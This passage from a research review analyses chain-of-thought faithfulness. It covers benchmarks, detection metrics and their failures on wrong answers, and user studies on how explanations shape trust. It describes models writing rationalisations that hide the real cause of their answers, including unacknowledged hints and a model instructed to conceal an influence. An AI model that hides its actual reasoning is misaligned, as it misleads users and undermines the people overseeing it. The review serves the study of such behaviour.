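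Shen and colleagues also argue that models tend to be open about their mistakes in logic and mathematics but invent misleading explanations when they lack knowledge. Their counts support this only slightly. The reasoning was unfaithful in 49% of wrong answers on logic and algebra, and in 54% of those on misconceptions and biology. These percentages come from the 84 faithful wrong answers they report on logic and algebra and the 123 unfaithful ones on misconceptions and biology. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 81 unfaithful wrong answers on the first pair of subjects and 105 faithful ones on the second.

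### Predicting the label from the answer

To find out what automated tests of faithfulness actually detect, Angdembay and colleagues compared several tests with the human labels. They also included whether the answer was wrong, which is information that wouldn't be available to a real test.

| Signal | All answers | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
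| Step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Number of steps that earlier text doesn't support | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Language model as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The numbers are AUROCs for detecting unfaithful reasoning. The judge's figures cover all 1,303 answers, and the others cover 633 answers from Llama and Qwen, which have step-removal scores in the release.

The AUROC of 0.696 measures how well a wrong answer predicts the unfaithful label, not how well the label predicts a wrong answer. For a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC is the average of two shares. In the full release, 69% of unfaithful chains have wrong answers and 71% of faithful chains have right answers, which average 0.70. In the other direction, 45% of wrong answers have unfaithful reasoning and 86% of right answers have faithful reasoning. These average 0.66, so the label predicts wrong answers slightly less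 well than 0.696 suggests.

None of the metrics detected unfaithful reasoning better than knowing that the answer was wrong, so a test could seem to detect unfaithful reasoning when it was mainly detecting errors. Splitting the answers into right and wrong removes this effect. Among the right answers, some metrics still did moderately well, though the number of steps alone reached 0.622. Among the wrong answers, none did clearly better than chance. The ranges of uncertainty are wide enough that a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

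### A score that ranks the reasoning backwards

A higher step-removal score should mean more faithful reasoning, because deleting steps changes the answer's probability more. But an AUROC of 0.349 is well below 0.5, so the score usually ranked the chains that people had called unfaithful as more faithful. The average scores show where this comes from:

| Human label | Average step-removal score |
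| --- | --- |
| Faithful, right answer | 0.230 |
| Faithful, wrong answer | 0.371 |
| Unfaithful, wrong answer | 0.397 |
| Unfaithful, right answer | 0.405 |

Correct answers with faithful reasoning changed least. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while an answer that depends on a made-up justification is easier to change. This fits Bentham and colleagues' point about models that don't need the written reasoning, and Yee and colleagues' experiment, where models sometimes recovered from errors without saying so.

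The explanation doesn't show that either the step-removal score or the human labels are right about faithfulness. The score measures whether the answer depends on the text, while the labels record whether the text looks like a genuine derivation. If a model wrote a sound derivation that its answer didn't depend on, annotators would label it faithful but it would score as unfaithful, and neither method would have observed the computation.

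### A judge that does worse on wrong answers

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the question, the options and the full response, but not the right answer, and scored the reasoning's unfaithfulness from 0 to 100. Its instructions said that a wrong answer can be reached faithfully. The judge's score was the only signal that did better than knowing whether the answer was wrong, but its AUROC fell from 0.830 on right answers to 0.679 on wrong ones.

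Part of this drop comes from the mix of subjects. The biomedical questions make up 29% of the wrong answers and only 1.5% of the right ones, and the judge did poorly on them in both groups. When the drop is calculated within each subject and then averaged, it is about 0.11 instead of 0.15. On algebra the judge did almost as well on wrong answers (0.880) as on right ones (0.905). The largest drop was on logic, from 0.799 to 0.624.

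Someone deciding whether to accept an answer should reject every wrong one, whether the explanation shows the model's actual error or hides a guess. A developer who wants to fix the model needs to know which happened, but the judge is least reliable on wrong answers.

In Angdembay and colleagues' study, the judge's unfaithfulness score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684. So asking a model whether reasoning looks unfaithful helps to find errors, even if the model doesn't know the right answer. But the judge may have done this partly by working out for itself which answers were wrong, and the result doesn't show whether the score adds anything to the answering model's own confidence score.

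### Did the annotators know which answers were wrong?

The annotators judging the text might have known which answers were wrong. If so, they may have looked harder for faults in the reasoning behind those answers, or mistaken an honest error for a rationalisation, and the 69% would partly reflect that bias. Their instructions were to read the question, the reasoning and the final answer, with no mention of an answer key. The published examples include the correct answer next to the label, but the annotators may not have seen it. Even without a key, they could have worked out many of the answers themselves.

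Angdembay and colleagues raise this objection and give three replies. First, the metrics fail on wrong answers and do better on right ones with both faithfulness labels. This is weak support because both labels come from the same annotation project, so the answer could have influenced both.

Their second reply uses cases labelled without annotators. They gave Llama and Qwen mathematics problems, and when a model got one wrong, they asked again with a hint at the right answer, such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure". If the model switched to the right answer without mentioning the hint, they counted its reasoning as unfaithful. They compared these cases with problems that the model had solved without a hint, so every answer in the comparison was right. The step-removal score again tended to rate the unfaithful reasoning as more faithful, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251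 for Qwen.

This supports the explanation for the step-removal score, since it compares problems the model could solve with ones it had failed. But it can't show whether unfaithful reasoning goes with wrong answers, because it includes no wrong answers. Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. When the researchers asked Llama the same problems again without a hint, it solved 59% of them.

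The third reply is that an annotation artefact wouldn't explain why a classifier trained on Llama's internal activity could separate faithful from unfaithful mistakes when the metrics could not. Its AUROC on unseen cases was about 0.67. The result for Qwen was too weak to count as a detection, so this evidence comes from one model and 144 wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues accept that their claim about unfaithful reasoning being concentrated on wrong answers still applies only to this benchmark's labels.

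### Uncertain answers that aren't more often wrong

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* avoids human labels by comparing two kinds of dependence. A strong language model first marks which earlier steps are needed to justify each later step and the final answer. The researchers then measure how much the answering model's probabilities change when it can see all of its steps, only the supporting ones, or none:

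D₁ = D_KL(P(answer | question, all steps) ‖ P(answer | question, supporting steps))

D₂ = D_KL(P(answer | question, supporting steps) ‖ P(answer | question))

unfaithfulness at the answer step = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

D₁ is the influence of steps that shouldn't matter, and D₂ is the influence of the steps that justify the answer. For answers of several words, the measure adds up the divergences for each word. Suppose a model answering a yes-or-no question gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with all its steps, 0.8 with only the supporting steps, and 0.5 with no steps. Then D₁ is 0.037 and D₂ is 0.193, so 16% of the answer's dependence on the steps is unfaithful.

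To check whether the score responds to a hidden influence, the researchers told the model that an expert had endorsed its answer and instructed it not to mention this. Unfaithfulness at the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems, and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set.

They then compared the score with the model's uncertainty about the words of its answer and with whether the answer was right. The score was clearly linked to uncertainty, with a rank correlation ρ (which runs from −1 to 1) between 0.33 and 0.80 across the models and question sets. It had no consistent link to correctness. This table gives the figures for the largest model, Qwen3-30B.

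| Question set | Uncertainty and unfaithfulness at the answer step (ρ) | Wrong answers and unfaithfulness at the answer step (δ) | Wrong answers and unfaithfulness of the whole response (δ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.64 | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| Harder mathematics (Omni-MATH-2) | 0.80 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| Questions that combine several facts (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.18 |

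Cliff's δ is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher score than a random right one, minus the chance of the reverse. Adding 1 to δ and halving the result gives the AUROC. For the answer step, the AUROCs for finding wrong answers are therefore 0.44, 0.44 and 0.63. On both mathematics sets, the right answers were slightly more unfaithful at the answer step. In every row, δ for the whole response has the opposite sign, so a reader couldn't tell whether a high or a low score should signal a wrong answer.

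Unfaithfulness correlates with uncertainty but not with error, even though uncertain answers are usually wrong more often. This is possible because two variables that each correlate with a third need not correlate with each other. If unfaithfulness correlates with uncertainty at 0.6, and uncertainty correlates with error at 0.3, the correlation between unfaithfulness and error could be anywhere from −0.58 to 0.94.

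There is also a plausible reason why this score would follow uncertainty. Deleting an irrelevant step hardly changes the probabilities when a model is nearly certain of its next word, but a small change to the reasoning can shift them a lot when two words are about equally likely. A model that has just written "so the total is 40" will usually assign a high probability to 40 as the answer, whether or not its arithmetic was right.

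For Qwen3-30B, one part of the score, D₂, was higher for wrong answers on all three sets, with δ values of 0.53, 0.25 and 0.42. D₂ measures the influence of the steps that support the answer. The link was weaker in the other models and nearly vanished in some cases. It is consistent with Bentham and colleagues' result, since a model depends on its written steps when it couldn't easily have answered without them.

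Training results from the same paper also suggest that accuracy and faithfulness can change separately. The researchers trained a smaller Qwen3 model on its own responses that reached the right answer. On MATH, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 78.2%, while the unfaithful share of the whole response rose from 17.3% to 19.8%. On the harder mathematics set, accuracy rose by 1.6 points and the unfaithful share stayed at about 22%. Adding objectives for faithfulness and efficiency lowered the unfaithful share on MATH to 18.3%, and accuracy was 78.8%.

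### Why the results disagree

One more definition gives the reverse of FaithCoT-Bench's pattern. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, call a chain of thought unfaithful if wrong reasoning leads to a right answer or right reasoning leads to a wrong one. They checked 50 of Llama 3.1 8B's answers by hand on each of six sets of questions about mathematics, logic and common sense. Adding up the six sets gives:

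| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right reasoning | 181 | 1 |
| Wrong reasoning | 27 | 91 |

Only 28 of the 300 chains are unfaithful under this definition, and 27 of them have right answers. Of the 272 faithful chains, 91 (33%) have wrong answers. Rejecting the unfaithful chains would discard 27 right answers and catch only one wrong one. Rejecting the chains with wrong reasoning would discard the same number of right answers but catch 91 of the 92 wrong ones.

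According to Li and colleagues, the reasoning in the 27 cases left out a fact that the question states, such as "Gary is quiet" in a logic puzzle, and the model seems to have taken it straight from the question when writing its answer. Their method, which recovers such facts before the model reasons, raised faithfulness by up to 5.6% and accuracy by up to 2.4%. They conclude that more faithful reasoning can lead to better answers. But making unfaithful reasoning faithful can't raise accuracy when the answer is already right, so the gain must come mainly from other questions.

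The measures disagree because they count different things as unfaithful.

| What counts as unfaithful | How it relates to correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| The model gives the same answer without the reasoning | More accurate models look less faithful |
| Deleting steps barely changes the answer's probability | Right answers with sound-looking reasoning look least faithful |
| The reasoning is wrong and the answer right, or the reverse | Nearly all the unfaithful cases have right answers |
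| The answer depends on steps that don't justify it | No consistent link |
| Experts see signs of rationalisation, gaps or contradictions | Unfaithful reasoning goes with wrong answers |

The first three definitions all penalise a model that can do without its written steps, or reach the right answer despite a mistake in them. Able models often do this, so unfaithfulness under these definitions tends to come with right answers. The experts' definition penalises gaps, contradictions and weak reasons, which models write when they can't work out the answer, so it tends to link unfaithfulness with wrong answers. It also overlaps with the false-premise argument, since a reader can find a contradiction or an unsupported leap without knowing anything about the computation.

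In the café example, where the right answer was 81, a model that writes "12 × 8 = 98" and still answers 81 would probably fail the same-answer test, and it is unfaithful by Li and colleagues' definition. The experts would probably have marked it as unfaithful too, because 98 − 15 isn't 81. A model that follows its slip to 83 would count as faithful by all three measures if it couldn't have reached 83 without the written steps. If we counted only cases like these, unfaithful reasoning would look like a sign of a right answer. But FaithCoT-Bench also contains many questions about misconceptions and biology, where a model is more likely to lack the facts than to correct a slip.

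In hint tests, the link between measured faithfulness and correct answers depends on whether the researchers' hints point to right or wrong answers. Young used only hints that pointed to wrong answers, so whenever a model switched to the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, its new answer was wrong. Angdembay and colleagues used only hints that pointed to the right answer, so the same kind of switch always gave a correct answer.

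## How much can a person gain from each property when deciding whether to accept an answer?

Suppose a person gains 1 point for accepting a right answer, loses 1 point for accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 for rejecting an answer. Someone who accepts everything scores, on average, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The highest possible average is the share of right answers, because a perfect judge would accept all of those and nothing else.

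This scoring applies to two sets of counts from earlier sections. On Ye and Durrett's artificial puzzles, the person accepts InstructGPT's answer only if the explanation written after it is true. On FaithCoT-Bench, the person accepts an answer only if the experts labelled its reasoning faithful.

| Strategy | Puzzles (checking truth) | FaithCoT-Bench (checking the faithfulness label) |
| --- | --- | --- |
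| Accept every answer | (137 − 113) / 250 = 0.10 | (789 − 514) / 1,303 = 0.21 |
| Accept only answers that pass the check | (120 − 9) / 250 = 0.44 | (682 − 281) / 1,303 = 0.31 |
| Perfect judgement | 137 / 250 = 0.55 | 789 / 1,303 = 0.61 |

Checking truth closes 77% of the gap between accepting every answer and judging perfectly, and checking the faithfulness label closes about 25%. These gains aren't comparable, because the models and questions were different, and a false statement is unusually easy to define in a short puzzle. To get the full gain in either case, a person would have to check perfectly, either by noticing every false statement in the puzzles or by knowing the faithfulness label, which took two experts three rounds of work.

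### When a signal is worth something

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* defines the value of a signal V as the improvement in the best achievable payoff:

IV(V) = R(V) − R(∅)

R(V) is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees V, and R(∅) is the average payoff of one who knows only the overall odds. A signal therefore has value only if it improves some decisions.

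The paper uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day loses 50 points, and getting caught in the rain without one loses 100, so it makes sense to carry one when the chance of rain is above one in three. Suppose it rains on 20% of days. A forecast that gives 10% on half the days and 30% on the other half contains information, but it has no value for this decision, because the best choice is still to leave the umbrella at home every day. A forecast that gives 0% on half the days and 40% on the other half would lower the average loss from 20 points to 15.

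Without a signal, the best choice was to accept every answer. Compared with that, truth added 0.35 points per question on the puzzles, and the faithfulness label added 0.10 on FaithCoT-Bench. These gains depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses L points instead of 1, accepting an answer makes sense only when it is more than L times as likely to be right as wrong. The table shows the gain from each signal at different penalties, assuming the person makes the best choice both with and without it.

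| Cost of accepting a wrong answer (L) | Value of checking truth (puzzles) | Value of the faithfulness label (FaithCoT-Bench) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0 |

The faithfulness label helps a person decide whether to accept an answer only when L is between about 0.5 and 2.4. Below 0.5, even the answers with unfaithful reasoning are worth accepting. Above 2.4, even the answers with faithful reasoning are too risky, because 29% of them are wrong. Someone asking about the dose of a medicine should therefore reject all of these answers, whether or not their reasoning is labeled faithful. Knowing whether an explanation is true helps over a much wider range of L, from about 0.2 to 13.

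Mistakes in checking quickly reduce the gains. Suppose L is 1 again, and a reader notices half of the false explanations in the puzzles but wrongly doubts one in ten true ones. The score falls from 0.44 to 0.23, still well above the 0.10 from accepting everything. A reader who judged faithfulness with the same error rates would score 0.23 on FaithCoT-Bench, only 0.02 more than accepting everything. Even a small effort to judge faithfulness could outweigh that gain.

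### Do people use the signal?

People often leave much of the available information unused. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* reanalysed the judgements of 5,524 people who tried to identify deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total available information value. People's own judgements contained about 15%, which rose to only about 30% after they saw the AI's predictions.

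Explanations don't necessarily close this gap. In an experiment from the same paper, 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's help. The researchers renamed and rescaled two of the six features so that the AI could use information people couldn't interpret. The AI's predictions reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points without an explanation and by 5.88 with a standard one, which listed how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. The reduction was 6.94 points when the display also highlighted the features that gave the AI information missing from people's own guesses. Because the researchers built the AI's information advantage into the task, the result is a proof of concept.

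A completely faithful display can even make errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments using a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. Some people saw the weights, which describe the model's whole computation, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment for which the two models gave different predictions.

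The test apartments included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for the odd combination, so its price was far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the model's weights stayed closer to this price than those who didn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. In a third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared.

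The fourth experiment tested whether this pattern occurs because the numbers on the screen distract people from the apartment itself. Some of the 800 participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again led people to stay closer to the inflated price if they hadn't seen the message, but made no significant difference if they had. The weights and the apartment's features were enough to reveal the mistake, but people needed to notice the features first.

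In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions more accurately than anyone else. Faithfulness therefore helped them predict what the model would do, but it didn't make them better at catching its mistakes.

### Right advice and wrong advice

An explanation can make people more willing to follow an AI's answer, whether or not the answer is right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

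On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's answer gave 88%, which wasn't a significant difference. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

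Book reviews were an exception. People corrected the AI's mistakes on them about 5% more often with explanations than without. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious errors.

They also tried showing arguments for two answers when the AI's confidence was low, which made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Doubting an answer helps only if the person can find a better one or, as in the accept-or-reject decision, simply turn it down.

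Chatbots write explanations by default, and these have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional model that was right half the time. Without explanations or links to sources, people agreed with 67.2% of the right answers and 78.2% of the wrong ones. With explanations but no sources, they agreed with 78.2% of the right answers and 82.8% of the wrong ones.

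Counting agreement as acceptance gives a score of −0.06 per question without explanations and −0.02 with them. Explanations raised the score slightly because they increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5. Both scores were still below the 0 that a person would get by rejecting every answer. The scores were low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Sources without explanations gave the highest score, 0.03, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one.

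Some explanations contradicted themselves in ways any reader could check. One wrong answer put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, and none of the 12 for right answers did, so a reader could have rejected every answer with a self-contradictory explanation without losing a right one.

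People agreed with these three wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The difference suggests that some people noticed the contradictions, but most didn't act on them. If the difference was entirely due to the contradictions, people rejected about 21 of the 129 answers they would otherwise have accepted. This estimate is rough because the researchers didn't add or remove the contradictions themselves, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

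### Arguments for and against

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied answers that people were unlikely to be able to check. High school graduates judged eight DeepSeek-R1 answers, four right and four wrong, to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each person saw one of five displays, with 25 people per display. The last column shows their choices as points, where perfect judgement would score 0.5.

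| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Points per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.031 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.075 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.080 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.104 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.105 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". That describes the one-sided argument fairly well, because people who saw it accepted more wrong answers. It describes the full reasoning less well, because people who saw it accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones.

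The full reasoning and the two-sided arguments score the same when both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty. If accepting a wrong answer carried a larger penalty, the two-sided arguments would score better, but above a penalty of about 1.4 points, even people who saw them would have done better to reject every answer. Overall accuracy ranged from 53.8% to 60.4%, and with only about 200 judgements per display, differences of that size could be due to chance.

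Two other papers suggest that the content of an explanation matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe (2026)*, explanations written by a language model led people to rely on the AI more than they did when they had only the document, and to miss more of its errors. *AI, Take the Wheel (2026)* measured 57 features of AI explanations in a question-answering game. How well an explanation was grounded in evidence was among the best predictors of both whether the AI was right and whether people chose its explanation.

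### Does it matter to people whether an explanation is faithful?

Most of these experiments compared an explanation with none, or one type with another, so they don't isolate the effect of faithfulness. A few come close to isolating it because they include an explanation that couldn't have described how the system reached its answer.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed people an image, an AI's label for it and the AI's confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. Some people also saw a heatmap. Two heatmap methods, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation, highlighted the areas that mattered most to the AI's label. A third used a separate program, with no access to the AI, to highlight the most prominent object. A final group saw three similar images from the AI's training data instead of a heatmap. The table shows how often the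 320 non-expert participants were right.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence score | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday images, heatmaps made without using the AI were about as useful as heatmaps meant to explain it. On dog breeds, people shown Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than people shown heatmaps made without using the AI, and all the groups did poorly. Two-thirds of the labels in the full set of images were wrong, partly because the researchers had altered some images to fool the AI, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time.

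Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether three common automatic scores for heatmaps predicted how accurate people were when using the heatmaps. The strongest correlation was only 0.22. This is little evidence about faithfulness, because the scores measure whether a heatmap overlaps with a box that a person drew around the object. If an AI recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the water and get a low score. They also calculated the correlations only for images that the AI had labelled correctly, so the results don't show whether better heatmaps help people catch mistakes.

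Bansal and colleagues made a similar comparison on their review tasks. In some conditions, one of the researchers chose the phrases to highlight, so they reflected a person's reading of the review and not the AI's computation. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between these highlights and ones that estimated which words had influenced the AI.

People also don't seem to recognise faithful explanations. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so they couldn't be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 got its answer. Yet participants said that these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning, although chains of thought aren't always faithful either. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and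 colleagues, in which people who saw responses one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine thought its responses gave a somewhat faithful account of how it reached its answers. Step-by-step answers and links to sources encouraged this belief, though neither shows what happened inside the model.

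### When faithfulness is worth having anyway

The value-of-information formula also applies to decisions other than whether to accept an answer, such as whether to repair a system, object to its rules or stop using it for certain cases. A faithful explanation can be valuable for these decisions even if it doesn't help a person tell whether the current answer is wrong.

Seeing a model's weights can help with debugging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their own model's weights to design the unusual apartments in their study. They saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they knew which apartments it would misprice. Seeing the same weights made participants worse at noticing the mistake, but the participants were pricing one apartment at a time rather than looking for weaknesses in the model.

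People may also need a faithful explanation to contest a decision. Suppose a lender turns down an applicant because of her postcode. She might have defaulted anyway, so the explanation needn't suggest that the decision was a mistake. But if she knows the real reason, she can object that lenders shouldn't use postcodes. If the lender tells her instead that she hasn't been a customer for long enough, she might wait two years, apply again and be turned down for the same hidden reason. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make a related point about courts, where policymakers may want to know that a model doesn't rely on race or something closely linked to it.

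A hidden bias can also matter more for future cases than for the current one. Suppose a company plans to use a model for 10,000 questions. The model is right 80% of the time on 9,000 of them, but only 30% of the time on the other 1,000, where an irrelevant detail sways it. If accepting a right answer earns 1 point and accepting a wrong one loses 1 point, accepting every answer scores 5,400 − 400 = 5,000 points. If a faithful explanation of one early answer mentions the detail, the company can stop using the model for that kind of question and score 5,400, even if the early answer was right. An unfaithful explanation that cited a different cause could lead the company to exclude the wrong questions.

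People can also find such a bias by editing the question, as Matton and colleagues did for the gender bias in the nursing example. But the tester has to suspect the right factor and have enough access to the model to vary it. A rejected applicant who receives one letter can't run this test, so she depends on the letter being faithful.
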